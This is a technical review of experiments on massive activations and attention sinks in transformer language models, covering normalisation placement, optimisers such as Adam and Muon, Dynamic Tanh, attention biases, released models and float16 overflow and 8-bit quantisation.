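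### Retraining a 7B model one change at a time

Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained a Llama-style model with seven billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then repeated the training many times, changing one group of settings each time. However, the 5,000 steps of two million tokens in their list of settings would total only 10 billion tokens. They report three numbers for each model.

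They compute perplexity on C4, a collection of web pages. The sink ratio is the share of heads with a sink. To measure it, they run 64-token texts through the model and count a head if some token in the first half receives more than 0.3 of its attention on average. A head that spread its attention evenly would give the first token about 0.07. The last number is the largest activation in the model. They don't report the median, so readers can't check whether that activation is also 1,000 times larger than a typical one.

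### Normalising what each block writes

"Sandwich" normalisation adds a second RMSNorm at the exit of each pre-norm block:

$$h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{RMSNorm}\big(F(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h))\big)$$

A second variant, from the OLMo family of models, keeps the output normalisation but normalises only the queries and keys on the input side.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
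| Pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, query-key variant | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |

Both variants predict text slightly better than the original and keep nearly all its attention sinks. Replacing normalisation with Dynamic Tanh, which squashes each entry separately, also kept the largest activation low, at 153.

Normalising the output has such a large effect because it limits how much each block can add to an entry. With learned weights of 1, RMSNorm sets that limit at 64, so a spike of 3,818 would need 60 of the model's 64 blocks to add the maximum to the same entry with the same sign, whereas in LLaMA2-7B a single feed-forward block produces the whole spike.

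But the learned weights can undo this limit. According to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025), OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 all normalise block outputs. OLMo-2-7B has no massive activations, but the Gemma models do, and Gemma 3's exceed 65,500. The most likely explanation is large learned weights in the output normalisation. Normalising the output makes massive activations harder to produce, but it doesn't rule them out.

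Shangwen Sun and colleagues take the result of 92 to confirm that models develop spikes mainly to influence queries and keys. That doesn't quite follow, because the query-key variant also computes the values and the feed-forward blocks' outputs from the raw hidden state. A spike in the thousands would pass directly into the sink token's value vector and could dominate the head's output. The spikes may therefore have stayed small because they had become harmful rather than because they were no longer useful.

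### Other feed-forward blocks

In pre-norm models, the feed-forward block produces the spike by acting as a quadratic amplifier. To test whether that design is essential, Shangwen Sun and colleagues replaced the block with a single linear layer, with additional attention, or with an older two-layer block that uses the GELU function.

| Feed-forward block | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
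|---|---|---|---|
| Gated (SwiGLU, the original) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Two layers with GELU | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Single linear layer | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| None (attention only) | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

The GELU block does not multiply two projections together, so its output grows only in proportion to a large input, yet its spikes are almost as big as those of a block that does. Quadratic growth is therefore not the only way to make a massive activation. The linear and attention-only models build theirs gradually over many layers.

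The pre-norm design, which all four models share, may explain this result. But if spikes serve a purpose, one would also expect training to produce them from whatever components a model has.

### When size and quality come apart

Shangwen Sun and colleagues also argue that the size of the spike has little to do with how good the model is. Some of their runs support this strikingly:

| Change to the original recipe | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
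|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| 200 billion training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| Loss only at positions 1,024–4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Loss only at positions 1,024–5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| Loss only at positions 2,048–4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| Loss only at positions 2,048–6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

Removing weight decay triples the spike and makes the model worse, while doubling the data halves the spike and makes the model better. The last four models were trained only on predictions made late in a text, so they were not trained to predict from a short context. Three of them have spikes of 30,000 or more at about the usual perplexity.

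In the learning-rate runs, however, better models had larger spikes. As the rate doubled four times, from 0.000075 to 0.0012, perplexity went from 11.8 to 10.7, 10.1, 10.0 and 10.2, while the largest activation went from 1,447 to 2,251, 3,818, 3,773 and 2,723. The only exception to the pattern is the near-tie between 3,818 and 3,773. The paper's phrase "largely independently" is therefore too strong for these runs.

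Even if the size of spikes were completely unrelated to model quality, that wouldn't show that spikes are useless. Normalisation removes a spike's exact size from the next block's input, so a model could depend on having a spike without depending on how large it is.

The low sink ratios in the last four rows may also be misleading. Shangwen Sun and colleagues measured them on 64-token texts, but those models were never trained to predict anything before position 1,024 or 2,048, and they may well form sinks in longer texts. If they don't, that is a problem for the gradient account, because fewer sinks should collect less gradient, which makes a spike ten times larger harder to explain.

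### What final perplexity can't settle

Each setting appears to have had only one training run. A fall from 3,818 to 92 is far too large to be chance, but a perplexity difference of 0.1 might be, so the safe conclusion is that the variants without large spikes did about as well as the original.

It is unclear whether these models trained as steadily. Shangwen Sun and colleagues do not report whether the loss spiked or how large the gradients were. As in their gating experiment, they used a learning rate far below the one at which Qiu and colleagues saw capped models diverge. A model might train without massive activations at a low learning rate but need them, or a substitute, at a high one.

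The sandwich model's 520 is also well above the threshold of 100, but it may fail the other half of the definition, which depends on the median. If every block adds a vector with a root mean square of 1, and these vectors are unrelated, the typical entry halfway through the model will be around 4, and 520 is only about 140 times that. Learned weights could change this estimate a great deal. The query-key variant is better evidence because its 92 is below 100, so it fails the definition whatever the median is.

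The hardest objection to answer is that a by-product of a design can still have a function within it. A model with a substitute for massive activations can do without them, but that doesn't mean they did nothing in models that lacked the substitute. Gated attention is one such substitute, and output normalisation may be another. Shangwen Sun and colleagues don't claim that the spikes are idle. The conference version of their paper, *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks* (2026), describes the spikes as "implicit parameters" and applies "architectural artifact" to their co-occurrence with attention sinks.

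### Peri-LN and the claim that massive activations do harm

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, measured training stability and argue that massive activations reduce it. Peri-LN is their name for normalising the input and output of each block, as in the sandwich design, along with the embeddings and the final hidden state.

They tracked the variance of hidden states in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. At the start of training, the variance in a pre-norm model grows roughly linearly with depth. After 6.3 billion tokens, it grows exponentially. With Peri-LN, each block adds an output of roughly fixed variance $\beta_0$, so

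$$\mathrm{Var}(x_{l+1}) \approx \mathrm{Var}(x_l) + \beta_0$$

and growth stays close to linear. A few entries can dominate a variance, though. In the LLaMA2-7B example with about 40,000 activations, the four massive ones alone add about 250 to the mean square, while the square of a median entry is 0.04. "Exponential growth" may therefore describe a handful of spikes and not the hidden state as a whole.

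The theoretical argument concerns the last weight matrix $W$ of a feed-forward block. Let $u$ be the block's intermediate vector and $a = Wu$ its output. In a pre-norm model, the gradient for a weight that reads entry $i$ of $u$ is proportional to $|u_i|$, so a very large intermediate entry produces a very large gradient. If the block's output is normalised, the gradient is at most

$$\frac{4\gamma\sqrt{D}\,\lVert u\rVert}{\lVert a\rVert}$$

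where $D$ is the width of the hidden state and $\gamma$ the learned scale. Doubling $u$ also doubles $a$, so the bound stays the same.

The danger this argument describes is mainly in the one or two blocks that write or cancel the spike. The large vector $u$ is inside the block, and every pre-norm block normalises its input, so a spike already in the residual stream doesn't make $u$ large in later blocks. The argument also takes the gradient arriving from later layers as given, but Chen and colleagues found that a large hidden state shrinks much of that gradient as it passes back through later normalisations. A spike may therefore raise one factor in the product while lowering the other.

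The experiments are more persuasive. Kim, Lee and colleagues trained models of three sizes on 30 billion tokens, with five random seeds each. Benchmark scores are averages over five tests.

| Size | Pre-norm loss | Peri-LN loss | Pre-norm score | Peri-LN score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 3.43 | 3.34 | 49.69 | 51.57 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.29 | 3.18 | 53.71 | 56.55 |
| 3.2 billion | 3.20 | 3.11 | 56.69 | 58.56 |

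Pre-norm models had many more sudden jumps in gradient size than Peri-LN models. The researchers left diverged runs, which were mostly pre-norm, out of the benchmark scores, so the scores understate Peri-LN's advantage. Peri-LN's results also varied less between seeds. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings, the standard deviation at 1.5 billion parameters was 0.34 points with Peri-LN and 1.53 without it. Gradient jumps still became rarer when the researchers fixed the output normalisation's learned scale at 1 and left the embeddings unnormalised, which suggests that the output normalisation itself reduces them.

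The loss differences correspond to about 9–10% lower perplexity, compared with 3% for the sandwich model of Shangwen Sun and colleagues. Kim, Lee and colleagues used a learning rate almost seven times higher, so output normalisation may help most when training is less stable.

None of this shows that massive activations caused the instability. Peri-LN changes the scale of every block's output at every token, and any part of that change could have helped. Qiu and colleagues came closer to removing only the large activations by capping them in a pre-norm model, and training got worse. The two results are compatible if pre-norm training is already somewhat unstable and large activations partly compensate. Peri-LN would then remove both the instability and the large activations that compensated for it.

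### Why the size collects in single coordinates

Normalisation can explain how a hidden state becomes large, but not why its size is concentrated in dimension 1415 or 2533. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain why this is puzzling in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. Every block reads the residual stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting those matrices to match would give a model that computes the same thing, apart from a slight dependence on the basis in the normalisation. Nothing in the design favours the original axes, so a large feature should point in an arbitrary direction, spread over thousands of coordinates.

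One study measured outliers in a 200-million-parameter model using kurtosis, which is about 3 when a vector's entries follow a bell curve and much higher when a few entries dominate. The outliers remained when normalisation had one learned scale instead of one per dimension. Rounding errors weren't the cause either, since rotating the trained model barely changed its loss. When models were trained with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks, they performed as well as the original, but the residual stream's kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3. When all blocks shared one rotation, the outliers reappeared in the axes that the blocks used for computation.

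That left the optimiser as the main suspect. Adam, the usual choice for transformers, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient, $m$, and squared gradient, $v$. It then updates the weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant. Because Adam does this separately for each weight, its steps depend on the choice of axes. Suppose two weights have a first gradient of (4, 1). Adam divides each number by its own size and moves in the direction (1, 1). If one turns the axes by 45 degrees, applies Adam and turns them back, it moves in the direction (1, 0). Plain gradient descent (SGD) moves in the direction (4, 1) either way.

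Elhage and colleagues only tentatively blamed Adam. Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this explanation by training the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with SGD. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

### What changing the optimiser removes

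Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, tried to keep Adam's speed without its bias towards the coordinate axes. Their optimiser, OrthoAdam, applies a fixed random rotation to each gradient, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. They combined it with "softmax-1", which adds 1 to the denominator of softmax so that a head can give little attention to all tokens at once.

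The table shows the largest activation, averaged over layers, in two 130-million-parameter models. Perplexity changed by no more than 0.4 in either model.

| Change | GPT-2, first token | GPT-2, other tokens | Llama2, first token | Llama2, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,018 | 1,015 | 4,623 | 1,627 |
| Softmax-1 only | 1,134 | 968 | 1,340 | 1,230 |
| OrthoAdam only | 4,285 | 433 | 4,686 | 1,629 |
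| Both | 318 | 262 | 161 | 157 |

Kaul and colleagues call adaptive optimisers the "primary contributor" to outliers, but in their experiments softmax appears to contribute more to the first token's spike. Softmax-1 alone removes most of that spike, while OrthoAdam alone removes less than half of it in GPT-2 and none in Llama2. OrthoAdam's clearest effect in GPT-2 is on the other tokens, whose large entries resemble outlier features more than massive activations. Outliers also depend on normalisation. In a shorter GPT-2 experiment with both softmax-1 and OrthoAdam, kurtosis was 3.0 when RMSNorm had a single learned scale and 381 when it had one per dimension, as in most current models.

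He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, also attribute extreme outliers to the combination of pre-norm layers and Adam-like optimisers. In a 125-million-parameter pre-norm model, they replaced Adam with SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated axes that it learns during training. Their measure of kurtosis fell from 61.4 to 5.1, and perplexity improved from 15.40 to 14.80. When they kept Adam but removed the usual normalisation layers, weakened the residual updates and controlled the attention scores, kurtosis stayed below 10 in a seven-billion-parameter model, compared with over 600 for pre-norm, at about the same loss.

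Their measure takes each dimension's root mean square over all tokens, so it doesn't separate massive activations from outlier features. A single activation of 2,622 in a text of 4,096 tokens is enough to raise a dimension's root mean square to 41.

A low kurtosis also doesn't mean that the hidden state is small. Rotating a vector can spread a spike of 2,622 over 4,096 coordinates at about 41 each without changing the vector's length. In Kaul and colleagues' 350-million-parameter model with both changes, the first token had a kurtosis of 3.1 and a largest entry of 388. If its roughly 1,000 entries follow a bell curve, their root mean square is around 100. The token's hidden state no longer has an outlier, but it is still large enough to shrink gradients as they pass back through RMSNorm.

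*S2D* (2026) calls outlier magnitudes "preventable artifacts" of Adam, partly because rotation removes them without loss of performance. This overlooks the difference between the hidden state's overall size and the concentration of that size in a few coordinates. Adam's bias toward coordinate axes explains the concentration well, but it is a weaker explanation for why the hidden state becomes so large.

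### Later tests of the optimiser account

Later work supports the claim that Adam depends on the choice of axes, but suggests that this dependence can also be useful. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) randomly rotated a model's entire weight space before applying Adam. GPT-2 then trained about 16% more slowly, so the usual axes help Adam. Some structured rotations did no harm or even helped, which is consistent with SOAP's good results.

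McClendon and colleagues identified a way Adam could maintain large channels. In Pythia-410m, the raw gradients that sustain these channels are about a hundred times too weak to offset weight decay. Adam divides gradients by their typical size, which makes a small but persistent gradient strong enough. They also cite a larger experiment by Park and colleagues (2025), who trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens without Adam and did not get the usual outliers.

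The preference for certain axes extends beyond outliers. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) matched individual coordinates of Pythia-160M with those of other language models. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, a small difference that appeared in all 12 pairs. Correlation ignores the size of a coordinate, so the difference reflects more than a few huge entries. The study didn't test whether Adam caused it.

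A newer optimiser, Muon, could provide a better test at full scale. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports that Muon's steps, like those of gradient descent, don't depend on the choice of axes in a simple factored model. According to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 was trained with a variant of Muon. If Adam causes large hidden states to concentrate in single coordinates, models like this should have fewer massive activations than Adam-trained models of the same design. The comparison would still be imperfect, because developers who use Muon typically train the embeddings with Adam.

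## Experiments that disagree about training without them

Several groups have made the same change to transformers before training and got different results. Replacing normalisation with Dynamic Tanh badly hurt one model and left another as good as before. Explicit attention biases removed massive activations from GPT-2 but apparently not from a Llama model. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the groups trained their models and what they counted as a massive activation.

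### Dynamic Tanh in three models

Dynamic Tanh (DyT) replaces each normalisation layer with a function that treats every entry of the hidden state separately:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma \odot \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$$

Here $\alpha$ is a learned number, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors. The output of tanh is close to its input for small inputs and levels off at 1 or −1 for large ones.

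This makes a spike almost useless. In the LLaMA2-7B example, RMSNorm turns the first token's spikes of 2,622 and 1,547 into 55 and 33, and shrinks the ordinary entries from 0.2 to 0.004. DyT with $\alpha = \gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ turns both spikes into 1 and leaves the ordinary entries at 0.197. After DyT, the spikes supply about 1% of the vector's squared length, compared with practically all of it after RMSNorm. An entry of 3 would come out as 0.995, so making it a thousand times larger would barely change the output.

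Activations stayed small in all three models trained with DyT. Qiu and colleagues trained the two-billion-parameter model below, Shangwen Sun and colleagues the seven-billion-parameter one, and Owen and colleagues the one-billion-parameter one.

| | 2B | 7B | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 28 | 32 | 16 |
| Width of hidden state | 2,048 | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| Training tokens | 120 billion | 100 billion | 100 billion |
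| Learning rate with RMSNorm | 0.0043 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 |
| Learning rate with DyT | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 |
| Largest activation with RMSNorm | 6,000 | 3,818 | 1,416 |
| Largest activation with DyT | 73 | 153 | 47 |
| Quality with RMSNorm | loss 1.964 | perplexity 10.1 | accuracy 50.3% |
| Quality with DyT | loss 2.216 | perplexity 10.0 | accuracy 49.9% |

The 2B model's loss rose by 0.252, raising its perplexity by about 29%. (The paper's figure of 0.259 is the difference from the baseline with gated attention.) The other two models hardly changed.

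Model size doesn't explain this, because the model that got worse is the middle of the three in both parameter count and depth, and has the same width as the 1B model. All three also trained on similar amounts of text.

All three results are compatible with DyT training well at low learning rates and failing at high ones. When the 2B model with DyT diverged at the baseline's rate of 0.0043, Qiu and colleagues tried 0.0005, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004, and only 0.0005 worked. The other two groups never went above 0.0006. The comparison is only approximate, because a learning rate's effect depends on batch size, and Owen and colleagues used batches about four times as large as Shangwen Sun's group did.

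The 2B comparison also changes both the normalisation and the learning rate. It compares a DyT model trained at 0.0005 with an RMSNorm model trained at 0.0043, and there is no RMSNorm result at 0.0005 to separate the two effects. A low learning rate can itself make a model worse. When Shangwen Sun and colleagues cut the rate of their ordinary model from 0.0006 to an eighth of that, perplexity rose from 10.0 to 11.8, a rise of 0.17 in loss. If the 2B model responds in the same way, about two thirds of its gap comes from the low learning rate. This estimate is rough because it relies on results from a different model.

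Initialisation may matter too. RMSNorm rescales any input to a standard size, but DyT leaves small inputs small, so embeddings with entries around 0.02 would reach the first block at that size rather than at 1. Owen and colleagues followed the advice of DyT's inventors and multiplied the embeddings by a learned factor initialised at the square root of the width, about 45, which would raise 0.02 to 0.9. They also raised the standard deviation of the initial weights from 0.006 to 0.02, after finding that other values gave drastically worse results. Neither of the other groups describes such adjustments, so the 2B model might have done better with them, although the 7B model apparently did well without them.

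### Do large outliers buy tolerance of high learning rates?

The DyT results suggest that normalisation, together with the outliers it encourages, mainly lets a model train at a high learning rate. The gradient account gives a reason to expect this. Under RMSNorm, a large hidden state shrinks the gradient that passes back through it. Under DyT, the gradient at entry $i$ is multiplied by

$$\gamma_i\,\alpha\,\big(1 - \tanh^2(\alpha x_i)\big)$$

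which depends on that entry alone. With $\alpha = \gamma_i = 1$, an entry of 0.2 keeps 96% of its gradient however large the spikes beside it are. One or two huge entries can't protect the rest of the token.

The 7B model with DyT had attention sinks in 61.0% of its heads, compared with 46.0% for the RMSNorm version. Chen and colleagues argue that gradients collect at sinks, so this model should have had large gradients there and no spike to absorb them. It still trained well at a learning rate of 0.0003. Either the spike's protection is unnecessary at such a low rate, or the gradients at the sinks were smaller than Chen and colleagues predict. Measuring those gradients would distinguish between the two explanations.

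Gated attention let Qiu and colleagues train the 2B model with DyT even at the baseline's learning rate, although a rate of 0.002 worked best and gave a loss of 2.041. Adding a small gate after every DyT layer, much like GatedNorm, lowered the loss to 1.969. An RMSNorm model with both kinds of gate, which is the fair comparison, reached 1.951. But the DyT model with both gates also came within 0.005 of the ordinary transformer with no gates, and its largest activation was 53. A transformer can therefore get very close to standard quality without normalisation layers or massive activations, if it has another way to rescale its values.

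DyT is a poor test of outliers alone, because it removes normalisation as well. Even without outliers, normalisation could help at high learning rates by keeping the size of each block's input steady while the weights change quickly. To separate the effect of outliers from that of normalisation, one could train three versions of the same model: ordinary RMSNorm, RMSNorm with activations capped at 100, and DyT. Each would need runs at learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0006, 0.0012, 0.0024 and 0.0048, with several random seeds and with initialisation tuned separately for each version.

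The capped model diverged at a learning rate of 0.0043, so the result at the top of this range is already fairly clear. The low rates would be more informative. If the capped model matched the ordinary one at 0.0003 and fell behind as the rate rose, large activations would be helping the model tolerate high rates. If it was worse even at 0.0003, they would also be doing something else. The final comparison should use each version's best rate, since tolerating a high learning rate is only valuable if it leads to a better or cheaper model.

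A penalty might be a better tool than a cap in such a test. *TWEO* adds a term to the loss that discourages extreme activations, and reports that this reduces them from over 10,000 to below 20 with no change to the architecture. Its models trained in 8-bit arithmetic and performed about as well as a 16-bit baseline. This conflicts with taking the divergence under caps of 10 and 100 to mean that an ordinary transformer can't train without large activations. The results may differ because a cap passes no gradient back from an entry above it, while a penalty provides a gradient that adjusts the weights producing that entry. Differences in learning rate could also matter.

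### Explicit attention biases

Mingjie Sun's group tried to make massive activations unnecessary by giving attention the constant that they supply. Mingjie Sun and colleagues added a learned key $\mathbf{k}'$ and a learned value $\mathbf{v}'$ to every head:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V;\mathbf{k}',\mathbf{v}') = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top\ \ \mathbf{k}']}{\sqrt d}\right)\begin{bmatrix} V \\ \mathbf{v}'^\top \end{bmatrix}$$

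Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and $d$ is the size of a head. The effect is like adding a token that every other token can attend to, except that it exists only inside the head and has no hidden state.

They trained three GPT-2 models, one standard, one with these biases and one with a learned sink token at the start of every text. All three performed equally well at the end of training. Only the model with biases had no massive activations, and its largest activations grew gradually with depth. The sink token probably didn't prevent them because it passes through the layers like any other token, so the model still has to turn the token's hidden state into a constant key for each head. A learned $\mathbf{k}'$ supplies that key directly.

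Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment and again found much smaller activations in GPT-2 with the biases. However, the model with biases scored lower on HellaSwag throughout training. The 2024 comparison relied on loss, which doesn't always reflect such differences. In LLaMA-1B, the biases didn't shrink the largest activation, which was 1,512 with them and 1,416 without.

Because the same group got both results with the same peak learning rate, the cause probably lies in the models or their data. The two models differ in size, feed-forward block, normalisation and training text, and the experiment doesn't show which difference matters. One clue is that when the text began with a start marker, LLaMA-1B with biases attended mainly to the extra key from layer 3 to layer 6, then returned to the start marker. The bias makes a spike unnecessary, but it doesn't make a spike harder to build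 or less useful. Training may therefore settle on either solution, or on a mixture of the two. DyT leaves less choice because a spike has so little effect on the next block's input.

### When the definition decides the result

Owen and colleagues also tested target variance rescaling, which rescales weight matrices during training to keep their spread near a chosen value. The ratios in this table come from dividing their largest activation by their median activation. Accuracy is an average over seven tests.

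| LLaMA-1B version | Largest activation | Median | Ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1,416 | 0.8 | 1,770 | 50.3% |
| Attention biases | 1,512 | 3.1 | 488 | 49.6% |
| DyT | 47 | 1.8 | 26 | 49.9% |
| Weight rescaling | 235 | 0.2 | 1,175 | 52.5% |
| Attention biases and rescaling | 158 | 0.7 | 226 | 52.0% |
| DyT and rescaling | 45 | 1.3 | 35 | 50.3% |

They conclude that attention biases failed to remove massive activations. By the definition they use, which requires a ratio of 1,000, the biases succeeded, because the median almost quadrupled. Weight rescaling cut the largest activation by a factor of six, yet the model still has massive activations by the same definition, because the median fell too. (With a median rounded to 0.2, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 940 to 1,570.)

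In this case the verdict of failure makes more sense than the definition. If the spike token's other entries are about as large as the median, the spike of 1,512 still supplies 99% of the token's squared length, so RMSNorm still passes an almost constant vector to attention. The same calculation gives 96% for the model with biases and rescaling, which Owen and colleagues count as free of massive activations. That model may still use a smaller spike in the usual way.

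DyT lowered accuracy by 0.4 points without weight rescaling and by 2.2 points when both models had it. Adding rescaling brought the DyT model back to 50.3%, but the RMSNorm model with rescaling reached 52.5%, and the gap on HellaSwag was 4.2 points. The rescaled models aren't exactly comparable, since the target spread was 0.01 with RMSNorm and 0.02 with DyT. The 0.4-point loss without rescaling is small enough to be chance, as DyT scored lower on four tests, higher on two and the same on one.

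### Released models

Some good public models have no massive activations, including GPT-OSS, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-Next, whose largest activation is 38.5. In GPT-OSS, the learned parameter in each head works like the extra key in the 2024 experiment, except that its score is the same for every query and its value vector is zero.

These models show that massive activations aren't inevitable, but they don't show what removed them or whether removing them did any harm. In tests by Owen and colleagues, OLMo-2-7B had a better perplexity than the earlier OLMo model, which has massive activations, on WikiText (5.76 against 7.14) but a worse one on C4 (12.35 against 10.60). The two models differ in training data as well as in where they normalise, so neither result can be attributed to the absence of massive activations. Developers also tend to release the runs that went well, so if a design without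 massive activations often diverged, the public would see only the runs that didn't.

Qwen3-Next shows how hard it is to find the cause from outside. It uses gated attention, and most of its layers use linear attention, so either feature might explain its small activations. Qiu's group tested both features in controlled two-billion-parameter models:

| Attention | Largest activation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
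| Full attention in every layer | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Linear attention in three of every four layers | 1,800 | 1.926 |
| The same mixture with gated attention | 1,100 | 1.921 |
| Linear attention in every layer | 510 | 1.933 |

Both features reduce large activations, and the models get slightly better. But the model closest to Qwen3-Next in this respect still reaches 1,100, almost 30 times the released model's 38.5. Qiu and colleagues also based a 24.6-billion-parameter model on the Qwen3-Next design, and it reached 1,960. Either something else about Qwen3-Next also lowers its activations, or the numbers measure different things. To compare the released models, the researchers averaged hidden states over all layers. If the 38.5 comes from those averages, it could hide a much larger spike lasting only a layer or two, the pattern Su and colleagues found in hybrid models.

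Newer open-weight models such as Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear also show that pattern, so recent hybrid designs have probably not eliminated spikes entirely. But without a threshold, we can't tell from the results which of these models have massive activations in the strict sense.

### A trillion tokens without the usual outliers

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) made the largest controlled attempt to train without outliers, in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They trained a Llama-style model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, with three changes that remove the special status of individual dimensions.

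First, they replaced Adam with Muon for most of the weights. Muon treats the gradient of a weight matrix as a whole. It writes the gradient as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the strength of each direction, and uses approximately $UV^\top$ as the update, so that every direction gets equal strength. Next, they gave RMSNorm one learned scale $\gamma$ for the whole vector:

$$\mathrm{SSNorm}(x) = \gamma\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert_2}$$

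A fixed scale had not worked, because one choice slowed early training and another made training unstable later. The last change deals with the embeddings, which are still trained with Adam to save time. It adds a learned matrix after the embeddings and another before the output layer, which can spread any outliers there over many dimensions.

They compared recipes on 100 billion tokens. The score is an average over ten tests.

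| Recipe | Excess kurtosis | WikiText perplexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 | 11.4 | 41.5 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | 1,575 | 11.4 | 41.5 |
| Muon for all weights | 361 | 11.7 | 41.0 |
| All three changes | 0.04 | 11.2 | 41.4 |

The model without outliers performs as well as the Adam model, and training took only about 2% longer. This is strong evidence that a model of this size doesn't need extreme values in single dimensions. Kurtosis also stayed near zero throughout the trillion-token run. The main comparison at that scale uses 4-bit arithmetic, which favours models without outliers, so the shorter runs are better evidence about quality.

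The table gives less support to the view that Adam alone causes outliers. Switching to Muon while keeping Adam for the embeddings barely lowered kurtosis. Adding just one of the other two changes to that recipe gave a kurtosis of 67 or 703, depending on the change. The usual RMSNorm and the embeddings can evidently maintain outliers even when Adam no longer updates most of the weights. A model like Kimi K2 could therefore have massive activations even though it was trained with a variant of Muon.

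Park and colleagues found no activation more than six standard deviations from the mean in the new model, yet many heads still concentrated their attention on the first tokens, forming attention sinks. In the Adam model, the queries and keys of these heads had very large values in a few channels, and most attention scores were strongly negative. In the new model, the large values were spread over many channels and the scores were more balanced. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so a head can form a sink either way.

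It is unclear whether the first token's hidden state is still large as a whole, which is what matters for protection from gradients. Suppose one token in a thousand is ten times as large as the others, and every token's entries follow a bell curve. Pooling the raw hidden states of all tokens would then give an excess kurtosis of about 24, so a value of 0.04 would rule this out. But the activation plots show the inputs to the attention and feed-forward blocks. If the kurtosis was also measured there, after normalisation, a value of 0.04 would not rule out a large first token, because normalisation gives every token the same length. Park's group has released the model's checkpoints, so anyone could compare the first token's root mean square with that of the other tokens before normalisation.

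## Numerical range and low-precision arithmetic

Training can fail because the weight updates go wrong, as discussed so far, or because a number doesn't fit the format in which the computer stores it. Massive activations can cause the second problem in two ways. They can exceed the largest number the format can hold (overflow), or they can force the format to space its values so widely that smaller numbers lose precision or become zero (a form of quantisation error).

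### Overflow in Gemma 3

Most models run in one of two 16-bit formats. The largest number in float16 is 65,504, while bfloat16 reaches about $10^{38}$ but is less precise. In *Fine-tune & Run Gemma 3*, Daniel and Michael Han (2025) found that activations exceeded the float16 limit in Gemma 3 models from 1 to 27 billion parameters. On older chips such as the T4 and V100, which have fast circuits for float16 but not for bfloat16, activations and gradients became infinite.

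A single infinite entry ruins a token. RMSNorm divides the token's finite entries by an infinite root mean square, which makes them zero. It also divides infinity by infinity, which is undefined, and the invalid result spreads to every sum that includes it. For this reason, Owen and colleagues had to test Gemma 3 in 32-bit arithmetic. They attribute the excessive values to the normalisation of block outputs, which fits the earlier suggestion that the normalisation's learned weights are large.

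RMSNorm can overflow at much smaller activations because it squares every entry, and 256 squared is 65,536, which already exceeds float16's limit. The square of LLaMA2-7B's largest activation, 2,622, is almost seven million. The Hans therefore computed normalisation in 32 bits and stored activations in bfloat16 between operations. They still used float16 for matrix multiplication, where normalisation has usually made the inputs small. The problem doesn't arise on chips that support bfloat16.

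### One scale for many numbers

Eight-bit integers run from −127 to 127, so storing activations in them requires a scale $s$:

$$\hat{x} = s\cdot\mathrm{round}(x/s), \qquad s = \frac{\max|x|}{127}$$

In the LLaMA2-7B example with about 40,000 activations, the maximum of 2,622 gives a step of about 20.6. Every entry below 10.3 rounds to zero. The hundredth-largest entry is 10.6, so only about 100 of the 40,000 remain nonzero.

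If the four massive activations were removed, the largest remaining entry would be 157, giving a step of 1.2, and the median entry of 0.2 would still round to zero. Giving each token its own scale works better. The table assumes, as before, that the activation of 802 is at the full stop, and that an ordinary token's largest entry is 10.

| Token | Largest entry | Step | Entries that become zero |
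|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 2,622 | 20.6 | below 10.3 |
| Full stop | 802 | 6.3 | below 3.2 |
| Ordinary token | 10 | 0.08 | below 0.04 |

The severe damage is now confined to the two spike tokens. Even there, it hardly affects the next attention block, because RMSNorm would have shrunk the lost entries to almost nothing anyway. The loss matters near the end of the model, where a late block cancels the spike. The ordinary entries should then regain their influence, but they can't if storing the residual stream in 8 bits has already erased them.

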